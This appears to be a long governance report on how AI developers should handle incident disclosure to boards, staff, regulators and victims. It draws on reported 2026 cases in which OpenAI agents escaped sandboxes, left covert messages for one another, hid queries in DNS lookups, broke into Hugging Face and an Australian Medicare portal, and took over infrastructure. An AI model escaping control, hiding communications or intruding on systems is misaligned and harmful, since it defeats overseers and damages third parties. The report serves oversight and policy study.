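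The committee and the workforce should receive different information because the risk of a leak grows with the number of people told. Suppose each reader independently has a 1% chance of leaking the details of the flaw before the patch arrives. With ten readers, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. Adding a committee of four raises it to about 13%, while adding 1,000 employees makes a leak almost certain. The 1% is invented. But unless directors are far more likely to leak than engineers, secrecy is a poor reason to refuse a committee that asks how the flaw works.

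### A director who runs a major customer

Not For Private Gain raised this conflict about two OpenAI directors. If an incident might affect customers, a director with ties to one of them learns of the danger before the others do, and could quietly have that company change its passwords or delay signing a contract. The director may also have to vote on when to warn customers and how much to compensate them.

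The director should receive the full board's summary but not the details about particular customers, and should leave for decisions on notices and compensation. Under Delaware law a conflict of interest does not by itself end a director's right to information, and Verstein notes that conflicted directors ordinarily leave the room for one transaction rather than permanently losing access to information. The customer should hear through the same channel, and at the same time, as every other customer in its position. If the customer is in enough danger that the director feels bound to warn it, the others probably need a warning too.

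If the customer is preparing to sue, the director and the developer may be adversaries, and the board can withhold its legal advice about the claim from the director. A director in this position is a poor choice for the safety committee, because many incidents involving released models affect customers and the director would often have to leave meetings.

### A chief executive whose own decision is under review

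Suppose the chief executive rejected a request for better monitoring a month before the escape. While the incident is ongoing, he still needs the operational facts, because he can commit money and staff faster than anyone else. He does not need to know which employees have spoken to investigators or what they said. The company should keep separate files for the response and the review, and he should have access only to the response files.

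A chief executive who is also a director could demand the review file under Section 220. The board can largely prevent this by openly forming a special committee with its own lawyers, as *Kalisman* allows. The committee should show him the relevant evidence when it interviews him and let him respond to the draft findings, because he may know a good reason for the decision. He should not choose the labels on documents about his own conduct.

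Someone other than the person who made the original decision should decide whether to restart the system, because a quick restart would suggest that the decision had done little harm. Similarly, eCFR's *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* allows defence contractors to temporarily exclude a senior manager from that access while the manager's clearance is pending, if an employee with the right clearance takes over the manager's security duties and the board affirms the arrangement. The security officer can never be temporarily excluded, so someone with a clearance always holds that post.

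An AI developer could adopt the same principle. If the review also covers the chief information security officer, the board should appoint a deputy with full access before it restricts the officer's access. Otherwise, the restriction meant to protect the review might leave nobody in charge who knows how the agents got out.

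## Telling staff about an incident while it is being contained

At a large AI developer, thousands of employees besides the directors, responders and evaluators run agents, use the same systems or hear that something has gone wrong. The company has to decide what to tell them before it understands the problem itself. There are good reasons both to keep an incident quiet and to announce it early, and they conflict less than they seem to because they mostly concern different facts.

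### Reasons to keep an incident quiet

Details of an incident may leak before engineers have repaired the flaw. On September 1, 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes model designs as among OpenAI's most closely guarded secrets. OpenAI's chief scientist called the story "confused", but the company opened a leak investigation. If staff might leak a model design, they might also leak a way out of a sandbox. This risk justifies withholding only what would help an attacker. A notice that agents have escaped and that nobody should start new runs on a certain cluster would help an attacker very little.

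Early accounts are also often wrong. The first explanation of the Hugging Face attack was largely wrong about the agents' motives, but nobody had to retract the statement that they had broken into another company. A company can tell staff what happened and admit that it doesn't know the cause. Staff who hear nothing will make up their own explanations.

Disclosing an incident can harm the victims or the investigation. Naming a company that has not yet secured its servers may attract other intruders, and witnesses who read one another's accounts may adjust their own. An employee at fault might delete evidence. These are strong reasons to withhold names and testimony, but they seldom justify hiding the fact that an investigation exists. OpenAI could easily have defended keeping its leak investigation secret, because the suspects were insiders who could wipe their phones. According to Hindustan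 Times, an OpenAI official nevertheless announced the investigation to staff.

### Reasons to tell staff early

A study of cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite suggests that staff notice things monitors miss. But nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, so staff are a useful backup to monitoring but a poor substitute for it.

People also can't recognise a pattern they have never heard of. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. OpenAI had a similar gap internally, between the team that saw the agents' message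 board in May and the responders who found it again in June.

This is the best argument for telling staff early. The drawback is that people who have just read about agents leaving messages for one another will start to see messages where there are none, and someone will have to check each report.

Secrecy weakens trust and lets managers hide their mistakes. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives complained that OpenAI's August 31 reply to an earlier letter had not mentioned two employees' warnings about poor monitoring. An early notice to all staff would not have shown how executives responded to those warnings either, because such notices rarely explain who approved what. Showing that takes a fuller account, written later by someone who did not make the decisions. Openness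 can also damage trust, because engineers who find their rough notes in a newspaper will write less down next time.

The arguments for openness support telling staff that an incident has happened and what behaviour to watch for. The arguments for secrecy apply mainly to methods of attack, victims' names and testimony, which a company can usually leave out. This is harder when the behaviour to watch for is itself the method of attack. The agent that escaped on September 20 did so by hiding questions in internet address lookups, and anyone told to watch for that would also know how to do it.

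### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

An early notice is of little use if the staff who read it are afraid to report what they see. Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The dispute that followed concerns what staff may tell outsiders about incidents and model safety, and it may also affect what they are willing to say inside the company.

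Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe their jobs in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. All three had worked on problems close to the summer's incidents. Korbak studied whether people can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and investigated why this had become harder with Astra-class models. He was also OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation. Balesni, a founding member of the research group Apollo Research, worked on misalignment and helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute and co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases.

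Balesni and Korbak had criticised the industry openly. On September 10, Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. A day later, according to The Standard, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy to be allowed to say so.

They were also involved in two internal disagreements, according to Hindustan Times. One was about new model designs that would reason for longer but write down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni circulated it at OpenAI and helped write a similar one, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. After OpenAI authorised him to discuss it, he says, he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets. The other disagreement was about METR's access. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president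 of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would see too little.

In September, OpenAI's security staff called in the three researchers and others for the leak investigation. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had set their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

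OpenAI says it dismissed the staff for breaking clear policies on handling sensitive information. In an October 9 note reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), its research leaders also described "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". They wrote that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. The company has not published the evidence or explained what the further breach was.

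The researchers' accounts differ from OpenAI's and, because OpenAI gave each of them a different reason, from one another's:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, without details and only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Talking to METR was his job, and he believes the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what agents think.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety groups, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He denies it.
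- Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. According to Financial Express, she says the company had given her that access for recruiting, that its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it, and that she opened one sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately.

All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker.

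OpenAI's objection to the disappearing messages is reasonable, because a company can't check what an employee told an outsider if the messages delete automatically, and an investigation into agents that hid their actions needed better records. Korbak replies that disappearing messages are a "basic security best practice" across Silicon Valley, which may be true but doesn't address the need for records. OpenAI also tolerated the researchers' blunt public posts in September, which is some evidence that they did not lose their jobs for criticism alone.

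However, Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was developing its policies for outside investigators as the work went on. If so, "clear policies" may overstate how clear Korbak's rules were. Wang's case is the hardest to understand. OpenAI told the Journal that it did not object to her access to the inbox itself, but it has not said publicly what it did object to. There is not enough public evidence to tell whether the dismissals were justified. It is possible that some of the researchers broke a rule and that their advocacy also made managers less forgiving.

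### The letter to OpenAI's safety bodies

On October 8 the researchers published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another internal body, the Mission Advisory Council. Financial Express reports that they also addressed it to board members. The letter does not ask for their jobs back. It asks OpenAI to:

- keep its promise to give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access
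- avoid developments that make its most capable models harder to monitor
- reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and set out clearly how they may work with outside safety groups

The letter also mentions a rumour that the three had shared a board-level memo. They say nobody at OpenAI had raised this with them, so they had never had a chance to respond.

An OpenAI research leader told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the recommendations, according to a Journal report quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The post points out that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it, so an early test of its sincerity would be whether it sets clear rules for working with outsiders. The public record contains no reply from the Safety and Security Committee.

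The committee is better placed than anyone outside to find out what happened, because it could read the investigation file and ask the board member and the executive whether Balesni discussed his proposal with them. It would not have to publish anyone's personnel record. The remaining staff would learn a good deal just from hearing that independent directors had examined the evidence, and whether they agreed with the dismissals.

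Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. His account is second-hand and he is a party to the dispute, but the committee could check it by comparing how many concerns staff raised each month before and after the dismissals, and how many staff gave their names. It could also commission an anonymous survey.

Anthropic has a rule of the kind the researchers wanted. In October it agreed to give METR staff access to its offices, tools and internal systems, and told its employees to share information with them except in certain categories, such as model architectures. Employees can follow this rule without guessing what they may share. OpenAI said the same month that it would soon announce further work with outside groups.

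The House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman on October 29 and requested answers by November 13. Constantin reports that they asked what the three people OpenAI had dismissed had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies.

In 2024 OpenAI dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, reportedly over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner says that this was a pretext and that he was fired for taking security concerns to the board. A few weeks earlier, the board had finished its inquiry into Altman's 2023 dismissal. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give information to the investigators. A board that wants to hear from staff has to give them a confidential channel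 and protect those who use it.

### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI within days of the dismissals and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. He worries mostly about ordinary carelessness, and thezvi notes that Robinson is not particularly concerned about human extinction.

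He mainly criticises what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system and strengthens its safeguards as problems emerge. He wrote that the company was sprinting from launch to launch without enough care, and that "the time for trial and error is over", according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as attributing this to "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise.

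OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It did both in September. But it paused training after an escape, which is the sequence Robinson was criticising.

Robinson did not run the incident response, and his essay is his own judgement of a culture. But Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of his critique "substantial and correct", which gives it more weight. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a similar claim when he sued OpenAI on November 16. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes him blaming the Hugging Face attack on a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. No court has tested the allegation, and OpenAI says it is being singled out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

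A company that learns by trial and error depends heavily on telling its staff about the errors. If only the team that discovers an error knows about it, the company takes the risk but learns little from it.

### California's protection for employees who report

In June 2024, current and former OpenAI workers published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns internally and publicly without retaliation, according to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024). A month later, The Express Tribune's *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024) reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements, which they considered too restrictive.

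California has since given AI workers some of this protection through *SB 53*, which took effect in January 2026. The law forbids developers of frontier models to retaliate against certain employees who report a danger, or to adopt a policy or contract that stops them from reporting. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the state's frontier AI law. Employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their superior, or a colleague who is also covered by the law and has authority to investigate or fix the problem. An employee who wins a lawsuit can recover attorney's fees.

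Large developers must also provide a way to report such concerns anonymously inside the company. The California statute requires them to give the person who made the report monthly updates, and to share "the disclosures and responses" with officers and directors at least once a quarter. They need not share a report with an officer or director it accuses of wrongdoing. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) describes the quarterly material as summaries, but the statute does not use that word. Managers would probably write any summaries, so directors should ask to see the original disclosures.

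A quarterly deadline is also far too slow for a live incident. If the team that saw the message board in late May had used this channel, its report could lawfully have reached OpenAI's directors in late August, six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The law sets only a minimum, so a company may send urgent reports to the committee's chair the same day.

The law leaves out many people and many kinds of report:

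- **Most employees.** Protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear who counts. All employees are protected when they report violations of the law itself, but only if California law governs their employment contracts.
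- **Contractors.** Lawmakers removed them from the bill, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee.
- **Smaller dangers.** The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Agents leaving notes in a software store would not obviously qualify.
- **Other recipients.** The list does not include journalists, the public, or outside evaluators such as METR.

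In the OpenAI dismissals, the last gap means that SB 53 would not protect Korbak's messages to METR's investigators as reports, even if they were entirely about safety. His warnings to superiors about losing the ability to monitor models might qualify for protection if he could show that the danger was specific and substantial enough. A developer can close most of these gaps itself by promising not to punish anyone who reports an anomaly in good faith to a manager, the committee or an approved evaluator.

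### Confidential reporting in aviation

After a TWA crash in 1974, the US Federal Aviation Administration set up a programme for pilots and others to report mistakes and near misses. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no such power, began collecting the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot who reports a mistake fills in a form with a detachable strip for a name and contact details. NASA's analysts may phone the pilot with questions. They then date-stamp the strip and return it without keeping a copy. They also remove details that could identify the pilot before the report enters a public database. If the report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA and others who can correct it.

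The pilot also gets limited immunity. FAA rules prevent the agency from using the report against the pilot, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can still make a formal finding, but it will waive the penalty if the pilot can show that:

- the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
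- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days

The returned strip is proof that the last condition was met. An AI developer could protect an engineer who misconfigured a sandbox and reported it within ten days, but not one who knowingly switched off a monitor to meet a deadline.

There is good evidence that protecting people who report incidents increases reporting. NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and now receives around 100,000 a year, though some of the growth comes from more air traffic and easier online filing. Denmark provides a cleaner comparison. In 2001 it introduced confidential reporting without punishment for air traffic controllers, and reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, presumably mainly because controllers were more willing to report.

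It is much harder to show that the reports prevent crashes. Flying became far safer over the same decades, but collision-avoidance equipment, radar and training also improved. Because the reports are voluntary, nobody can use them to measure how often a problem occurs.

Confidentiality would be weaker inside an AI company than in aviation. Hundreds of thousands of Americans hold pilot's licences, but perhaps only six people know how a particular cluster is configured, so their managers could easily guess who reported a problem with it. An outside body that collected reports from several developers could better conceal who made them, and could also warn one company about another's mistakes. If OpenAI's staff had told such a body what they saw in May, Anthropic might have searched its old test runs for escapes weeks earlier.

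### Notices in three stages

A company can reconcile most of the arguments for secrecy and openness by telling staff different things at different times.

1. **At once.** Staff learn that an incident exists, what behaviour to watch for, what to stop doing, which evidence to keep and whom to call. The notice separates what responders know from what they suspect.
2. **When the flaw is fixed.** Staff learn how the agents got through. If other organisations use the same software, this waits until they have had time to install the patch.
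3. **By a date set at the start, such as 60 days.** Staff receive a full account, including earlier warnings, who had authority for each decision and what remains unknown. Sixty days should usually be enough. METR released its detailed report in late August, as Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes, about six weeks after the attack ended.

A first notice in late May could have read: "Agents in training have been leaving messages for one another in the package store, and some have reached the internet. The cause is unknown. If you see either, stop the run, save the logs and call the incident commander." The people who responded in June would then have known that the message board was not new. The notice would have revealed little, because the agents were using a login that OpenAI had issued to them.

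Managers should need the safety committee's approval to delay any of the three stages. They would have to give a written reason and a new date, and the notice would go out unless the committee agreed to the delay by the deadline. For the first stage, the committee's chair, acting alone, could approve a delay of a day or two, for example if the police asked for one. Managers could remove attack details and personal data without approval, but they could not decide on their own to tell staff nothing.

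Each notice should repeat that the company will not punish anyone for reporting in good faith, and should name the outside groups staff may talk to and the channels they may use. A rule naming these groups and channels might not have prevented the OpenAI dismissals, but would have made it much easier to judge whether the researchers had broken it.

If 5,000 employees each spend two minutes reading a notice about an incident, they use about 170 hours in total, roughly a month of one person's work. That time is well spent on a serious incident but wasted on a routine one, and staff would soon stop reading the notices if they covered routine incidents. The company should therefore notify everyone only about events that justify a same-day call to the committee's chair, and send notices about other incidents only to the teams that run similar agents.

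Reporters will probably learn of any notice sent to thousands of people, so the company may have only hours to contact affected organisations before they read about the incident in the news. Some first notices will be wrong, and the corrections will be embarrassing. The full account may also help people who sue the company, so its lawyers have a reason to keep asking for delays.

The committee also takes a risk by approving a delay. If the agents cause another incident before staff are told, there will be a written record that committee members knew about the danger and agreed not to tell the staff who might have spotted it.

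## Reports owed to regulators, affected parties and the public

A safety committee can let managers delay a notice to staff, but it can't extend a deadline set by law. The shortest of these deadlines is 24 hours, so directors will rarely have time to debate whether an incident needs reporting. They have to agree in advance who makes that decision and how soon they will hear about it.

### Four sets of reporting rules

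California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same definition but sets a shorter deadline. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and IRMI says it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under the amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, reports go to a new office inside the state's financial regulator.

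Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) distinguishes two reporting duties in the EU's AI Act. One covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The other covers the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers report to the Commission's AI Office. The Act requires only that these developers report without undue delay, while a code of practice sets deadlines in days. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can choose another way to comply with the Act, but OpenAI signed the code.

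BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists reporting deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the disruption is enough to start the two-day period, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Developers then owe an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025).

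The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents, those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. This rule applies to Alphabet and Microsoft, and to Anthropic since its listing. As of July 2026, it did not apply to OpenAI, which was still private. Listed companies must also describe each year how their boards learn about cyber risks, so a company with no such process has to disclose that or set one up.

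| Rules | What counts | What starts the clock | Deadline and recipient | In force | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from tampering with or stealing a model, or from losing control of it; harm from a catastrophic risk; or deception of the developer that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Discovering the incident | 15 days, to the state's Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 1, 2026 | Yes |
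| New York's RAISE Act | The same | Deciding that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it | 72 hours, to the new state office; 24 hours for imminent danger, as in California | From January 1, 2027 | Yes, if the company develops or runs the model at least partly in New York |
| EU AI Act and code | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; and, under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, to the AI Office | Duties since August 2, 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026 | Partly |
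| SEC rule | A material, unauthorised event on or through the company's systems that endangers those systems or their data | Deciding that the incident is material, which the company must do without unreasonable delay | Four business days, in a public filing | Since December 2023 | Yes, because the rule does not depend on what kind of software was involved |

The event that starts a reporting deadline matters as much as the number of days allowed. In California, a company that knows the facts but has not yet classified them could argue that it has not "discovered" a critical safety incident. New York's wording makes that argument much harder, because the deadline also starts running once the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A board can remove the temptation to delay classification by requiring a written decision on every boundary crossing within,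 say, 48 hours.

The fines are too small to make large developers report on time. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A large developer could lose more than that from a short launch delay. Directors who knowingly let the company miss a statutory deadline may also face a claim for breach of their duty of oversight.

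### An agent that enters another company's server

This illustrative case assumes that New York's law is already in force. A listed developer has signed the EU code and works partly in New York. On a Monday morning, its staff learn that an unreleased model entered another company's server during a hacking test. The model read some files but changed nothing, and nobody knows of any loss.

Nobody has died or been hurt, so only the deception category in California's law could apply. The state's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without human supervision and models that evade their developer's control, but only where there is a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or of damage above $1 billion. If the agent left through a connection that someone had forgotten to close, no reporting deadline applies. If it falsified its logs to hide where it had been, staff must judge whether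 this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If they conclude on Monday that it does, the company has 15 days from then to report the incident.

**New York.** The analysis is the same, but the report would be due on Thursday morning.

Under EU rules, a report would be due by Saturday if the breach is "serious" and the rules cover the model. Coverage is harder to determine, because the Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release, whereas signatories to the code are expected to manage risk throughout a model's life. A model on its way to market may therefore be covered, while a prototype that its developer never means to sell probably is not, even though the risk to the company whose server the agent entered is the same.

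The SEC's rule covers the developer's own systems and data. If the agent left those intact, the developer may have had no incident under the rule, even though the other company did. If the agent took over the developer's servers on its way out, managers must decide whether the event is material. If they decide on Wednesday that it is, the filing is due the following Tuesday.

So in the mildest version of this case, the European reporting deadline may be the only one that applies. None of the four sets of rules requires the developer to tell the company whose server its agent entered. Data-protection law or a contract might require it, but the agent may not have touched personal data, and the two companies may have no contract.

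Managers should decide whether each definition applies, because the work is legal and technical and the time is short. A board vote would add little, since directors would rely on the same lawyers. The board should approve the policy beforehand, including a rule that doubtful cases get reported. The safety committee should see every decision not to report a boundary crossing, with the reasons. If the first report reaches the committee's chair within 24 hours, it arrives before any of the deadlines in this example.

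SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. This is one report that fits the committee's meeting schedule, and directors can read it before it goes out and compare it with the incidents they have heard about.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website shows what can happen when nobody has a clear duty to warn the victim. On June 18, 2026 (early on June 19 in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events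 that followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later released to parliament.

The agent found that it could run commands on the server through the portal's public interface without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information, deleted anything, or kept a way to get back in.

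OpenAI missed the breach for almost eight weeks. The company discovered it while reviewing past runs after the Hugging Face intrusion, and its security team had recorded it by August 12. OpenAI then waited 29 days before telling Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. On September 10, at 2:42 a.m. Canberra time, it emailed an address the agency uses for tip-offs from the public.

The agency's security team found the email about 36 hours after it arrived, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not hear about it until nine days after the email. The government caused most of this delay, although a phone call from OpenAI to a senior official would probably have shortened it.

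On October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Sam Altman had declined to attend. The inquiry's chair, Jo Briskey, called the late notice of the breach "utterly unacceptable". Kwon said OpenAI had "wanted to understand more of the facts" first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

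This was a poor reason to wait. Services Australia confirmed in September that the flaw existed, so OpenAI had known for four weeks about a way into a government server that the server's owner did not know about. OpenAI had moved faster in July, when it told JFrog about the flaw in the package store within about a day, perhaps because OpenAI's own systems depended on the repair.

Kwon also explained why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers. He said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for "technical counterparties", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. A director might have noticed sooner that breaking into a foreign government's health website was also a diplomatic problem. By August 12, OpenAI's safety committee had been overseeing the company's review for nearly three weeks, but the public record does not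 show whether anyone told the committee about the Medicare breach.

OpenAI now says it will notify affected parties immediately, even if it does not fully understand what happened. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had warned the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. He credited new real-time monitoring, so the improvement came from faster detection as well as a greater willingness to disclose. Australia is considering a compulsory reporting scheme, which OpenAI says it would welcome because, according to Kwon, the company had been trying to invent a standard for its own voluntary notices.

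### Notices to more than 100 organisations

Services Australia was one of many organisations that OpenAI notified of misaligned agent activity. The total had passed 100 by September 26, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reports that the recipients included four Australian government bodies.

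The notices came from a search through about 50 petabytes of records. According to Information Age, OpenAI said in the week before the Sydney hearing that the search was using about 7,000 dedicated processors and costing more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI expects the work to take months. So far it has found nothing worse than the Hugging Face attack, according to CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*.

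A count of organisations is a poor measure of severity. One agent can cause minor trouble for a dozen websites, and OpenAI included cases in which models had only used internet access in unintended ways. A committee reviewing the same search would want to know how many organisations had suffered an intrusion, how many had since fixed the flaw, and how long each had waited to be notified. The waiting times would show whether the Medicare delay was unusual.

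OpenAI's September framework for publishing incidents, which came with six new cases, matters because California and New York keep official incident reports confidential by exempting them from their public-records laws. Each state will instead publish anonymised totals once a year, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. Anyone who wants to know what a particular company's agents did will still depend mainly on that company, on victims or on journalists.

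The system's weakness is that OpenAI selects the cases. The company knew that its agents had taken over the German wiki, but it decided not to disclose this, so someone outside the team that selects the cases needs to check its choices. The safety committee could read the list of events that staff considered and rejected. OpenAI could also publish how many runs it searched and how many incidents it found, as Anthropic did when it reported six incidents in 141,006 runs.

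### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's operating company in San Francisco. The state alleges in its 31-page complaint that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and misled the public about it. The complaint describes the Hugging Face attack as "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state disputes what OpenAI suggested when it called the attack a "warning shot" for the world, which is that nobody could have foreseen it.

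California makes two claims against OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). One is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is that its testing is a public nuisance, because the danger to businesses and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe tests. The complaint also cites the Australian breaches and the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

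Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted by AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The figure comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents were not necessarily cyberattacks.

Neither claim is for a late report under SB 53. That fits the example above, in which an intrusion without injury or deception falls outside California's definition, though the state may have had other reasons for choosing broader laws. The state seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations, the total for both would be only $400,000, but it could count them differently and reach a much larger sum. The state also wants a judge to order changes to how OpenAI operates and to take away any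 profits from the alleged misconduct, which would be more serious for the company.

The reported allegations concern OpenAI's testing, culture and public statements, not any particular decision by the board or its safety committee. The state has not named any individual director as a defendant, although it has reserved places for 100 defendants it may identify later. However, the Foundation is a defendant, and the safety committee is part of its board. If the case goes ahead, the state could ask for the committee's minutes, which might show what directors knew in May and June.

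OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out OpenAI over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". In an email to the Associated Press, he pointed to the company's technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and new framework (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Other laboratories have also had escapes, which is some defence against the charge of unusual recklessness, but not against the charge that OpenAI's statements about safety were misleading. No court has ruled on either charge.

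### Early disclosure, accuracy and unpatched flaws

Hugging Face, the victim of the July intrusion, announced the break-in before it knew who was responsible. It might have waited indefinitely for a complete account, because OpenAI had the evidence that identified the intruder. OpenAI went public quickly, one day after its responders made the connection, but it had said nothing publicly about the warning signs its staff had seen since May.

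A company can publish the fact of a break-in and leave out the motives until it understands them. This addresses the usual argument for waiting, which is that early reports may contain errors and corrections seldom reach everyone who read the first version.

The argument is weaker still for reports to regulators, because the laws allow for incomplete first reports. California and New York both let a developer amend its report, and the EU code provides for updates every four weeks. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A company that reports early and labels its guesses as guesses therefore takes little risk under that law.

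When a flaw is unpatched, a company has good reason to warn the system's owner at once and to delay releasing details to the public. The SEC rule similarly lets a company leave out technical details that would hamper its response, but the company can postpone the filing itself only if the US attorney general finds a serious danger to national security or public safety.

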